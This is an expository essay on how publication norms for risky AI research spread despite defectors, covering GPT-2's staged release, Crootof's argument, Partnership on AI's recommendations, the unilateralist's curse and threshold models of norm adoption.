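# Partial Compliance with Publication Norms in AI Research, and How the Norms Spread

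## Publication norms in AI research and the claim that they spread despite defectors

Publication norms are the expectations a research community shares about what to assess, disclose or hold back when publishing. In artificial intelligence, the term usually comes up over work that someone could misuse, such as a program that writes plausible fake news or a technique for forging video of a real person. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, describes such norms as covering when, how and where research is published. One norm included in the survey is pre-publication review, an informed and serious discussion of the ethics of publishing a work, held before it comes out.

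These norms have no legal force. Researchers follow them because colleagues, reviewers or employers expect it, or because they have come to expect it of themselves. Compliance means doing what the norm requires, whatever the motive. An author who adds a paragraph on possible misuse only because the conference would otherwise reject the paper has complied. Researchers have internalised a norm when they follow it out of conviction or habit, even when no one is watching. Advocates of publication norms mostly hope for internalisation, though outsiders can mostly observe only compliance.

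The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (October 2019) that every norm has people who do not follow it, but that public criticism of bad excuses still helps a norm take hold. She was writing about a single disputed release, and an older, opposing norm already existed.

### The openness norm and the parts of a publication

Machine learning researchers had long expected one another to share their work. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) describes a very strong norm of sharing data, algorithms, models and papers freely, both to spread the benefits of research across society and to let other researchers criticise results and build on them. Crootof adds that the field's early leaders created this norm deliberately. Researchers also defended the norm. *The tension between openness and prudence in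 responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the backlash against the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* for putting its articles behind a paywall, and notes that leading conferences had begun to demand code and datasets from authors.

AI researchers can publish a paper, a dataset, code and a trained model separately. The paper describes a method and its results. Training code uses the dataset to produce the model, and sampling code runs the model to produce output. The model consists of weights, or parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and the sampling code can use the system at once, and can adapt it to a new purpose with a little further training, called fine-tuning. Someone who has only the paper must collect data, write code and pay for computing. A laboratory can therefore publish its ideas in full and still keep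 most people from using the result.

Besides the choice of what to release, Whittlestone and Ovadya consider when to release it and to whom. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) places the options on a spectrum from full publication to non-disclosure. The spectrum is useful, but it obscures how independently content, timing and audience can vary.

The openness norm had many defectors before anyone proposed a norm of restraint. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always published systems that others could run. Many left out the models, data or source code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

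### The staged release of GPT-2

The disputed release was GPT-2, a language model that the research laboratory OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it can write by predicting one word after another. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full version had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper, sampling code and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model.

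OpenAI's stated reason was the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its post listed four worrying uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or faked content on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for discussion and to reduce the number of organisations initially able to release something similar.

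In its February post, OpenAI gave no timetable for larger versions but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In a May update, it introduced the phrase "staged release" for publishing a family of models step by step while watching for misuse. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The model sizes cause some confusion because OpenAI later found that its first parameter counts were wrong.

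| 2019 | Size in the early posts | Size in later posts |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million |
| May | 345 million | 355 million |
| August | 762 million | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million |

Each step roughly doubled or tripled the size of the public model. In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in the AI and security communities. OpenAI said that in deciding to publish the 355-million-parameter version, it considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others were likely to replicate the work, how strong demand was for harmless uses, and whether anyone had seen misuse.

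By August, four universities and institutes were studying the models. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI described its dealings with other laboratories as "difficult, but possible". It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet released a full-size model.

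OpenAI released the full model, with code and weights, on 5 November. Readers in a further Cornell survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version, and OpenAI took the small increase since August as a reason to go ahead. But the increase was small because the August model was already public, and a developer who releases in stages can nearly always make the same argument for the next model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI thought too low for a detector used alone. Still, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Others had by then released larger language models, so holding back the full model would have protected little.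 OpenAI said it had finished the staged release to give the community a complete test case.

From the first day, some observers welcomed the caution, or at least the conversation. Others, Crootof reports, accused OpenAI of fear-mongering and of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". According to Whittlestone and Ovadya's summary, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton thought withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous play for publicity. By the time the full model came out, the caution had become a joke in the press. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) announced the release.

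The absence of known misuse does little to show which camp is right. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the release may have been slow enough for people to prepare. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

### Crootof's argument

Crootof published her essay on 24 October 2019, twelve days before the final release of GPT-2. She started from the premise that AI researchers had no agreed obligations when they published, and she left open whether GPT-2 had been dangerous enough to withhold. Governments, companies and professional bodies had produced many sets of ethical principles, but only a few, including OpenAI's charter, allowed that limited release might sometimes be right.

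She proposed a list of things for researchers to weigh, much longer than OpenAI's list of misuses. It covered accidents and slow structural damage as well as deliberate abuse. It also included who might suffer, how likely and how lasting the harm would be, whether the victims could trace it to its source, and what benefits the world would lose if the work stayed private. She thought AI researchers could build on the long debates over the same questions in nuclear physics, the life sciences and cryptography. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* is more cautious about borrowing from other fields. It finds that the AI debate had borrowed heavily from computer security, and suggests that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in that field.

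She then turns to what she calls the pretext problem. If a community accepts safety as a reason for secrecy, an organisation can cite safety when it really wants to protect its commercial position. She answers that openness has many forms. A laboratory that keeps its weights private can still tell the public what the system does and why it is withholding them, and others can then compare the credibility of the safety concern with the commercial value of the secret. Critics can say publicly when the reasons "don't pass the laugh test", and through this criticism the norms "will be further defined, refined and internalized".

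Crootof grants that "all norms enjoy only limited compliance". She expects that some researchers will never make a good-faith assessment, a sincere attempt to judge before publishing what harm the work could do, just as some already did not share their work. She thinks it would be a valuable advance in itself if the whole field imagined bad outcomes so regularly that it became second nature.

Besides criticism, she wants peer review to encourage such assessments, and she mentions legal liability, tax incentives and conditions on research grants. She thanks Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement, for conversations that informed her essay, and OpenAI thanks her for comments on drafts of the announcement. These ties don't affect the logic of her argument, but they are a reason to check other sources for her statement that OpenAI had already succeeded as a "norm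 entrepreneur", a person or body that promotes a new norm by argument or example.

### What would count against the two claims

The argument contains two empirical claims, and they need different evidence.

The claim that some researchers will always defect is almost impossible to refute as worded, since one defector anywhere confirms it. Evidence against it would be a publication norm that held across a whole field for years, even among people who stood to gain money or reputation by breaking it. The claim matters mainly in combination with a second one, which Crootof leaves mostly implicit, that a norm with defectors is still worth having. Her comparison with openness only partly supports this second claim. A shared dataset is useful even if other laboratories share nothing, but withholding a model protects nobody once another laboratory has released an equivalent. If defectors regularly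 publish what others have withheld before anyone can use the delay to prepare, a norm of withholding fails even with high compliance. A norm of assessing risk is less vulnerable to defectors, because each researcher who follows it may notice a problem whatever the others do.

The claim that criticism spreads the norm is causal and much easier to test. It would be weakened if criticised researchers and their colleagues carried on as before, or changed only the wording of their papers. It would be equally weakened if practice improved just as fast where nobody had been criticised, or improved only once a conference made a rule. A worse possibility is that criticism teaches researchers to keep quiet about risks.

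GPT-2 gives some grounds for that worry. The loudest criticism was aimed at a laboratory that had published its fears and its reasons, and much of that criticism defended the openness norm. As evidence that the new norm was spreading, Crootof lists several teams that limited their own releases in the following months, but those teams were following an example or accepting an argument. Her essay has no case of a researcher who offered a pretext, was ridiculed and then behaved differently.

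Her three verbs also describe processes that can happen separately. A public quarrel can define a norm by making people argue about what counts as a good reason, and refine it when they discover that a rule is too crude. Both of these would show up in guidelines and editorials, but internalisation would show up only in what researchers do when no one is checking.

### Four ways of not complying

The word "defector" suggests bad faith, and a good deal of noncompliance is nothing of the kind.

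Some researchers know what the norm requires and openly refuse to follow it. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) draws on two years of meetings held by the organization, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. Some researchers the coalition heard from thought the consequences of their work were outside their remit and that they should focus only on scientific progress. Others may oppose any restriction on publication because they consider openness a fundamental value.

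Other researchers assess the risk honestly and publish anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace disagreements about whether to publish to three sorts of belief. People disagree about the risks, since secrecy has dangers too, above all the concentration of power in a few rich laboratories. They disagree about whether restriction works, given that another group may soon build the same thing. They also disagree about the future, and those who expect far more dangerous systems soon will want to practise restraint now, even on harmless ones. Whether a researcher who publishes on such grounds has broken the norm depends on what the norm requires. The researcher has complied if it requires good-faith assessment, as Crootof asks, but critics could count the same act as a breach if it requires withholding dangerous work. Any figure for compliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm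 it measures.

A third group does not know the norm, or does not know how to meet it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which grew out of two workshops that May, describes AI's publication norms as fragmented and in many cases contradictory. It predicts that the burden of stricter norms will fall hardest on new scholars in countries where AI research is young. Partnership on AI found that even some researchers who felt responsible for the effects of their work were confused about what, if anything, to do.

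Finally, surface compliance means meeting the form of a requirement without serving its purpose. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute feared that statements on the social impact of research would become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived work. This form of partial compliance is the most likely to involve bad faith, though an author who is tired, rushed and unsure what to write may produce the same empty paragraph as a cynical one.

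Criticism can't be expected to have the same effect in all four cases. A researcher who hadn't heard of the norm may need only to be told about it. An open refuser has already heard the case for the norm and rejected it. An honest dissenter may be right, in which case the norm should change. A surface complier may learn to write a better paragraph without complying more fully.

### The pretext objection

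Pretextual nondisclosure, or withholding work out of self-interest while citing safety, is also a form of surface compliance. Concern about it predates GPT-2. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which itself proposed risk assessment before publication in some technical areas, noted that when AI researchers did withhold results, they usually did so for intellectual property reasons. It warned that new policies could reduce openness more than safety required if the real motive was competition between companies, and it asked anyone who adopted restrictive practices to state their reasons publicly.

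Crootof's reply builds on the same idea, and for GPT-2 it worked up to a point. OpenAI had published samples, test scores, a list of uses it feared and a list of what it was withholding, which gave critics plenty to attack. But critics could not run the model, and the evidence needed to test a safety claim tends to be in whatever is withheld. OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand, though it believed they were fairly representative, and the outside institutions that later examined the full model were its partners.

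Another limit of the laugh test is that it catches only laughable excuses. A company may sincerely fear misuse and also profit from secrecy, and it will then give a true and respectable reason for secrecy it would have chosen anyway. After a year and a half of further discussion, Partnership on AI still found it difficult to tell legitimate concern from the protection of proprietary technology.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned that a body overseeing publication, such as a journal, an ethics board or a committee that enforces norms, might reduce threats to public safety but also, whatever its motives, engage in gatekeeping and suppression. People already at the margins of the field could find their work shut out "under the guise of best practices". Public reasons are a weaker remedy here, because a sincere reviewer can still exclude people. The institute proposed choosing reviewers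 from varied backgrounds and keeping a record of papers rejected as too risky, with data on subfield, affiliation and demographics so that others can look for discrimination. It still favoured stricter norms, with safeguards against gatekeeping.

Crootof sees part of this. She notes that closed publication favours large institutions over small ones, and she asks, without answering, whether the research team, its employer, an independent board or a government should do the weighing.

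### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In May 2021 the Partnership on AI tried to write the norm down in a white paper. The paper makes two recommendations to each of three groups: individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

It proposes that researchers report more in their papers: what the work contributes, why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it used. The computing figure helps readers estimate what a malicious group would have to spend to train a similar model. Researchers should also make discussing consequences a normal part of their work, for instance through seminars. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a project can still change course, and commend staff who point harms out. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how seriously authors have engaged with the consequences of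 their work. A separate process, with experts from several disciplines, should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

Those two judgements are kept apart because authors would learn to play down the risks if a frank account of them could get a paper rejected. Partnership on AI wants reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of risk, however alarming its content. It also expects more discussion from more significant work. An incremental paper may need only a sentence citing an earlier discussion, while a major advance calls for original thought about what it newly makes possible.

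The white paper holds that the responsible course for most research is to publish as widely as possible, with redaction or staged release reserved for rare cases. Its norm is therefore largely to assess and disclose risks, which is close to what Crootof had asked for, but it relies on a different motive. Crootof expected public criticism to teach the norm, whereas Partnership on AI recommends praise. It lists fear of a public backlash, of losing funding, and of a rival publishing first among the reasons researchers avoid mentioning risks.

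The white paper is not binding, and it carries a notice that it does not represent the views of any particular member. It acknowledges that authors and overstretched reviewers could lose time, that badly designed rules could breed resentment, and that people could "game" superficial policies by following only the letter. A published list of possible misuses might also help someone looking for one. The white paper does not define risky research, but it suggests that the field might one day sort its work into levels, as biologists do with their laboratories. It also offers an incomplete list of warning signs, such as techniques that make an activity vastly easier to scale or that make it possible to impersonate people.

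## Theory: how a few researchers can undo the restraint of many

Partnership on AI wanted researchers to withhold work only in rare cases. Defectors matter most in those cases, because one group that publishes a dangerous result makes it available to everybody. That group may not be reckless or greedy.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a team of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help someone build a weapon or develop a defence against one. Most of the team think the risk is too great, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, making it public. This example illustrates the unilateralist's curse, in which a group takes an action too often because any one of its well-meaning members can take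 it alone.

In their model, several groups already have the same result. Publishing it has a true value to the world, which is the same whichever group publishes and is negative if the world would be better off without the publication. No group knows this value, so each estimates it with some random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is negative, and let p be the chance that any one group wrongly estimates it to be positive. Each group then holds back with probability 1 − p, and all n groups hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

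If the true value is −1 and errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, a group wrongly publishes only when its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five groups, the chance that all of them decide correctly is 42%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with 20 groups the chance that at least one publishes rises to 97%.

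The most optimistic group decides the outcome, even though the average of the 20 estimates would be fairly accurate. As the number of groups grows, the highest estimate rises further above the truth. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates the prize wins it and overpays.

Every group in the model cares only about the common good, and none is biased towards publishing. A group that publishes has sincerely assessed the risk and concluded that publishing would do slightly more good than harm. The good-faith assessment that Crootof asks for is therefore not enough by itself to prevent the curse.

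More careful assessment weakens this effect. If all five groups assessed carefully enough to halve their typical error, each would be wrong about 2% of the time, and the chance of publication would fall from 58% to 11%. If only four did so, the chance would be 23%. On these assumptions, a norm of careful assessment helps considerably even if one group ignores it. But the calculation covers only errors that groups make independently, so it doesn't account for a danger that the whole field has overlooked, which careful groups would miss too.

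The curse also works in reverse when any one of several people can block an action, because the most pessimistic of them then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. If a co-author, a manager and three reviewers could each stop a paper, the publication process would suppress too much useful work for the same statistical reason.

A possible real case comes from biology. A research team ordered fragments of DNA by post and assembled from them the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that does not make people ill. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether this was an example of the unilateralist's curse. It's hard to be sure, since journals reject papers for many reasons and the benefits may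 have justified the risk. But the case has the structure of the curse, because authors need only one willing journal. AI researchers who post their own papers and code don't need a journal at all.

### Remedies that depend on other people

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group would avoid the unilateralist's curse if everyone did the same. They suggest several ways to apply it.

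The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is hard when they don't know who else has the result, or when describing the evidence would reveal the secret. They may also still disagree after sharing what they know.

A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if every other group is holding back, so it should estimate the value of publishing as if it were the most optimistic group. In one worked case, where the true values of projects vary around zero, the best policy for two groups is to publish only when the estimate exceeds 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make this correction reliably, and researchers deciding whether to publish a paper rarely have a number to compare with the threshold.

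The remaining approach is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means deferring to a procedure while keeping one's own opinion. The procedure might be an existing law or custom, or a majority vote among those able to act. Where no vote is possible, each party can guess the result and follow it. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, although nobody would accept it.

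In the example with five groups, a majority vote would cut the chance of a harmful publication from 58% to about 3% if every group respected the result. If one group takes part in the vote but then publishes whenever its own estimate is positive, the chance rises to 17%. That is more than five times the chance under full compliance, but still much lower than the chance without a vote.

Deciding who should vote is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means is biased towards going ahead. In AI, the voters would be the laboratories that had already chosen to build the system.

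### Objections to the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post that applies game theory to the decision to write a dangerous paper, argues that rational altruists would not behave like the groups in the basic model. A researcher who thinks the paper worth writing should notice that her choice matters only if nobody else would write it. In that case, the others presumably all think it a bad idea, and she is no wiser than they are. But if everyone reasons this way, the others' silence carries no information, and she is back to her own judgement. In the stable solution, people with a favourable impression write the paper only some of the time.

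In the post's example, 15 researchers have impressions that are right three times in four, and they think publishing a harmful paper is as bad as leaving a useful one unwritten. Each researcher with a favourable impression should write the paper with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if everyone follows their impressions, and a useful paper goes unwritten about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in fewer than 2% of cases.

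Rationality helps, but much less than voting. The post cites evidence that firms bidding in federal auctions are impressively rational about the winner's curse. But firms that overpay find out and can bid lower next time, while a researcher who publishes something harmful may never learn of the harm.

Another objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise against their own argument, is that much of what people now count as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Hornbein (2020) takes the objection further in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, arguing that loyalty, punishment and the loss of funding already hold dissenters back, so a further principle of conformity would mostly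 slow progress. He adds that in areas such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones. They also accept that the curse may once have been useful because it offset excessive deference, but they suspect that modern science has lost much of that deference. The objection is even weaker in machine learning because the field's older custom was to share. Researchers who go along with their colleagues therefore publish their code, and have to explain themselves only if they withhold it.

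A commenter on Hornbein's post questioned the assumption of shared values, which is a more serious difficulty for AI. If one group values openness for its own sake and another cares mainly about preventing misuse, they may agree on every fact and still disagree about publishing. Their estimates then have no single true value to scatter around, so the average has no special authority. But Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreements over AI publication stem from beliefs about why openness and prudence matter, and people can test at least some of those beliefs.

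Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer has flagged possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch such mistakes. Where such institutions exist, individual overoptimism does little harm and may even be useful. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, badly regulated activities and new technologies. He thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fit all three descriptions.

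### Why researchers publish first

Unlike the groups in the model, real researchers also want credit, jobs and grants for themselves, and most scientific credit goes to whoever publishes first.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the penalty for coming second. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public repository of protein structures, to find teams that had raced to the same discovery. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), they analysed more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. The losers were almost 20% less likely to get into a top-ten journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations over the first five years. But scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, according to an earlier version of the work (Hill and Stein, 2023).

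Coming second is therefore a setback but seldom a disaster, at least in structural biology. Withholding a result is worse, because the group may have no paper to show for it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that "tenure is seldom granted for papers the authors refrain from publishing".

Competition is also strongest where the rewards are largest. Hill and Stein found that the most promising structures attract more teams and that those teams rush to publish, according to a summary in Jotwell, an online review of legal scholarship. If AI works the same way, more groups will pursue a result that is both dangerous and prestigious, and they will have less time to think about the consequences. That would raise both n and p in the formula.

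The fear of losing a race also discourages the simplest remedy, which is for researchers to discuss their plans with each other. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, argues that most scientists rationally keep their plans to themselves, and so miss advice that might have warned them of a hazard. He suggests that if other experts had known of the horsepox project, they might have proposed reporting that the virus worked as a vaccine without mentioning where it came from. He wants experts to review the riskiest projects confidentially before the experiments begin.

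A group that withholds a result immediately gives up the credit for it, while any benefit goes to strangers. If a rival then publishes the same result, the group has lost the credit without making anyone safer. Each group that holds back also leaves fewer competitors for those that don't, so publishing becomes more rewarding as restraint spreads. Companies that sell access to their models can profit from secrecy, so a strict norm of withholding would probably hurt academics and students the most.

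### What a delay is worth

Restraint by most groups may still delay a dangerous result, even if somebody will eventually publish it. Suppose that 20 groups are working towards the result, and that each would take ten years on average to publish it, a rate of 0.1 a year. If they work independently, and success is equally likely at any moment, their rates add up to 2 a year and the expected wait is 6 months. If 90% of them hold back, the remaining two have a combined rate of 0.2 a year, and the expected wait is 5 years. The chance that the result appears within the first year is then 18%, compared with 86% if nobody holds back.

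The table below sets these waits beside the unilateralist's curse, using the earlier example of a harmful result with a true value of −1.

| Groups out of 20 that do not hold back | Expected wait for a result nobody has yet | Chance that somebody publishes a harmful result all 20 already have |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 months | 97% |
| 10 | 1 year | 82% |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 50% |
| 2 | 5 years | 29% |
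| 1 | 10 years | 16% |

Half the field can hold back and achieve rather little, and most of the benefit comes from the last few groups to join. The right-hand column also applies only if the compliant groups withhold a result regardless of their own opinion of it. A norm has no effect if it persuades only the groups that would have decided against publishing anyway.

Assuming that all groups are equally fast can overstate the effect of partial compliance. Suppose two leading groups have a rate of 0.8 a year each, and the other 18 share a rate of 0.4. The total is still 2 a year, so the expected wait without any restraint is still 6 months. If only the two leaders defect, the expected wait is seven and a half months, so compliance by 90% of groups adds about six weeks. The share of groups that comply is therefore a poor measure of the delay unless one also knows how fast the defectors are.

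The assumption of independence may also fail. If cheaper computing brings the result within every group's reach in the same year, removing 18 of the 20 groups will hardly change the date.

News that a result exists can also speed up other groups. With 20 equal groups, of which 18 hold back, the first to succeed is probably one of the 18. If it announces its success but withholds the details, and the two defectors then work five times as fast because they know the result is possible, the expected wait until one of them publishes the details drops from 5 years to about 17 months. This complicates Crootof's answer to the pretext problem, which is that laboratories should tell the public what a withheld system does and why they are withholding it.

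Criticism can have the same effect. Esvelt observes that specialists already knew laboratories could assemble large viruses, but that news coverage of the horsepox synthesis explained the possibilities to everyone else. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel over a publication shows bad actors which methods experts fear. They note that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

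Even a long delay protects people only if someone uses the time to prepare. Whittlestone and Ovadya think that delay could make a substantial difference if it gives people time to build defences, which assumes that a defence is possible.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing a piece of research would give more help to people who want to misuse it than to people trying to stop them.

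A paper is most useful to attackers who can understand it and afford to apply it, but who could not have worked out the result themselves or obtained it from one another. These attackers are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is published. A new idea helps skilled people who had nearly reached it, code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help those who can't pay for the training. A laboratory that publishes its paper but withholds the weights therefore stops some attackers and still helps others.

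How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they would have known of the danger anyway, how many people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how easily it can spread. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user. Locks are harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to it, the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

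Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often closer to the locks than to the software, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which few would want to give up. Detection also has limits. When the team behind Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, filtered its output through their own detector, they found that the remaining articles were harder to detect. Publication may also teach the defenders little, because large technology companies employ many AI researchers and might have reached the same insights unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases".

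An honest assessor can use this framework and still decide to publish. The Grover team released their code and dataset, and later the weights, because they thought that malicious groups could easily build a similar system and that defenders needed one to study. The decision also depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues reason that sharing an easily discovered hazard does little harm if the attackers are few and highly skilled, but could do more if they are many and unskilled, because they might never have found it alone.

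Withholding information can also do harm. When researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013, they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because no antitoxin was known to work against it. This limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. Once other laboratories received the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework deals only with security, and mainly with deliberate misuse. It leaves out unemployment, military instability and nearly all the ordinary benefits of open science. A researcher may accept that a paper will help attackers slightly more than defenders and still publish it for its medical value.

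Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular reason for publishing, that another group will soon do it anyway. Two master's students at Brown University used a similar argument when they published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is sensible, because if each of 20 groups publishes on the grounds that the other 19 will, all 20 will publish, and each group will have been right only because the others reasoned the same way.

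But those who follow the rule first may sacrifice as much as those who follow it later, and achieve much less. Among the 20 equal groups, the first to hold back lengthens the expected wait by about ten days. If 17 others are already holding back, the next one adds 20 months. How much a researcher achieves by complying therefore depends mostly on how many others she can expect to do so.

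## Models and experiments on how norms take hold in a group

Many researchers will wait to see what their colleagues do before they follow a new publication norm. This kind of conditional behaviour is central to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms, in which a person follows a norm if she believes that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough of them think she should follow it too (a normative expectation).

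What people expect others to do usually agrees with what they believe others think is right, but the two can conflict. For example, officials in a corrupt civil service may all think bribery is wrong and still expect one another to take bribes. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) tested which belief matters more when they conflict. They used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to split money with another player who has no say. The experimenters pushed the dictators' expectations towards selfishness or towards fairness. When the expectations conflicted, what dictators expected other dictators to do significantly predicted their own choices, while what they believed other dictators thought was right had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for the first belief.

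This result suggests that visible violations weaken a norm even among people who still believe that everyone approves of it. But an experiment can miss a small effect, and the recipient can't retaliate against a selfish dictator. Researchers depend on their colleagues for reviews, jobs and invitations, so other people's approval probably matters more to them than to the players.

Still, the result complicates Crootof's claim that public criticism spreads a norm, because criticism also publicises the breach. A critic who complains that the whole field ignores the risks of its work gives researchers a reason to think this is normal. Calling one paper an exception to good practice implies that most researchers behave better. If people mainly follow what others do, criticising a paper as an exception should work better than criticising the whole field, though Bicchieri and Xiao didn't test either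 kind of criticism.

### Thresholds

People differ in how many others they need to see join in before they do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this number a person's threshold. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example is a riot, but the model applies to any choice between two options whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others choose each one.

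A group of 100 researchers might each have a threshold for discussing possible misuse in their papers, meaning the number of others who must do it before they will. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 starts even though nobody else has. Her example is enough for the researcher with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the researcher with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 adopt the practice.

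Suppose the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first researcher still starts, but everybody else is waiting for at least two others, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer would probably conclude that the first community cared about misuse and the second did not, although their members are almost identical. Granovetter's main lesson is that one cannot safely infer what individuals want from what the group does.

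The example also shows that the effect of a permanent defector depends on which researcher defects. If the researcher with threshold 99 never adopts, the other 99 still do. If the researcher with threshold 10 never adopts, adoption stops at 10, because the next person needs to see 11 adopters. One more unconditional adopter can prevent this. If the researcher with threshold 99 instead adopts without encouragement, two people start the process, and adoption continues past the defector until it reaches 99.

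Granovetter describes the process with the equation r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t and F[r(t)] is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r(t). If 60% have joined today, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by tomorrow. The process stops when nobody new joins.

A small change in how widely thresholds vary can also greatly change how many people join. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of this variation, is just below 12.2, about six people join. When it is just above, nearly all of them do, because the wider spread includes enough people with low thresholds to keep the process going.

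Multiplying F by the share of people willing to join at all accounts for permanent refusers. The table below does this for a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, assuming refusers are spread evenly across the group.

| Share who refuse whatever others do | Share who finally adopt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 35% | 65% |
| 40% | 7% |

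When refusers make up 35% of the group or less, they reduce compliance only by their own number. At 40%, too few early adopters remain to persuade the others, and most people who would have complied never do. The exact percentages depend on the chosen curve, but the pattern supports part of Crootof's case. A norm can spread to everyone willing to follow it despite a sizeable group of defectors, but a slightly larger group can make it fail.

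Nobody knows the thresholds of AI researchers, and even if somebody knew them, chance would make the outcome difficult to predict. Granovetter imagines drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In about half of these crowds, either nobody acts or only one person does, because the crowd happens to lack someone with a very low threshold. Two conferences that draw on the same community could therefore end up with different norms.

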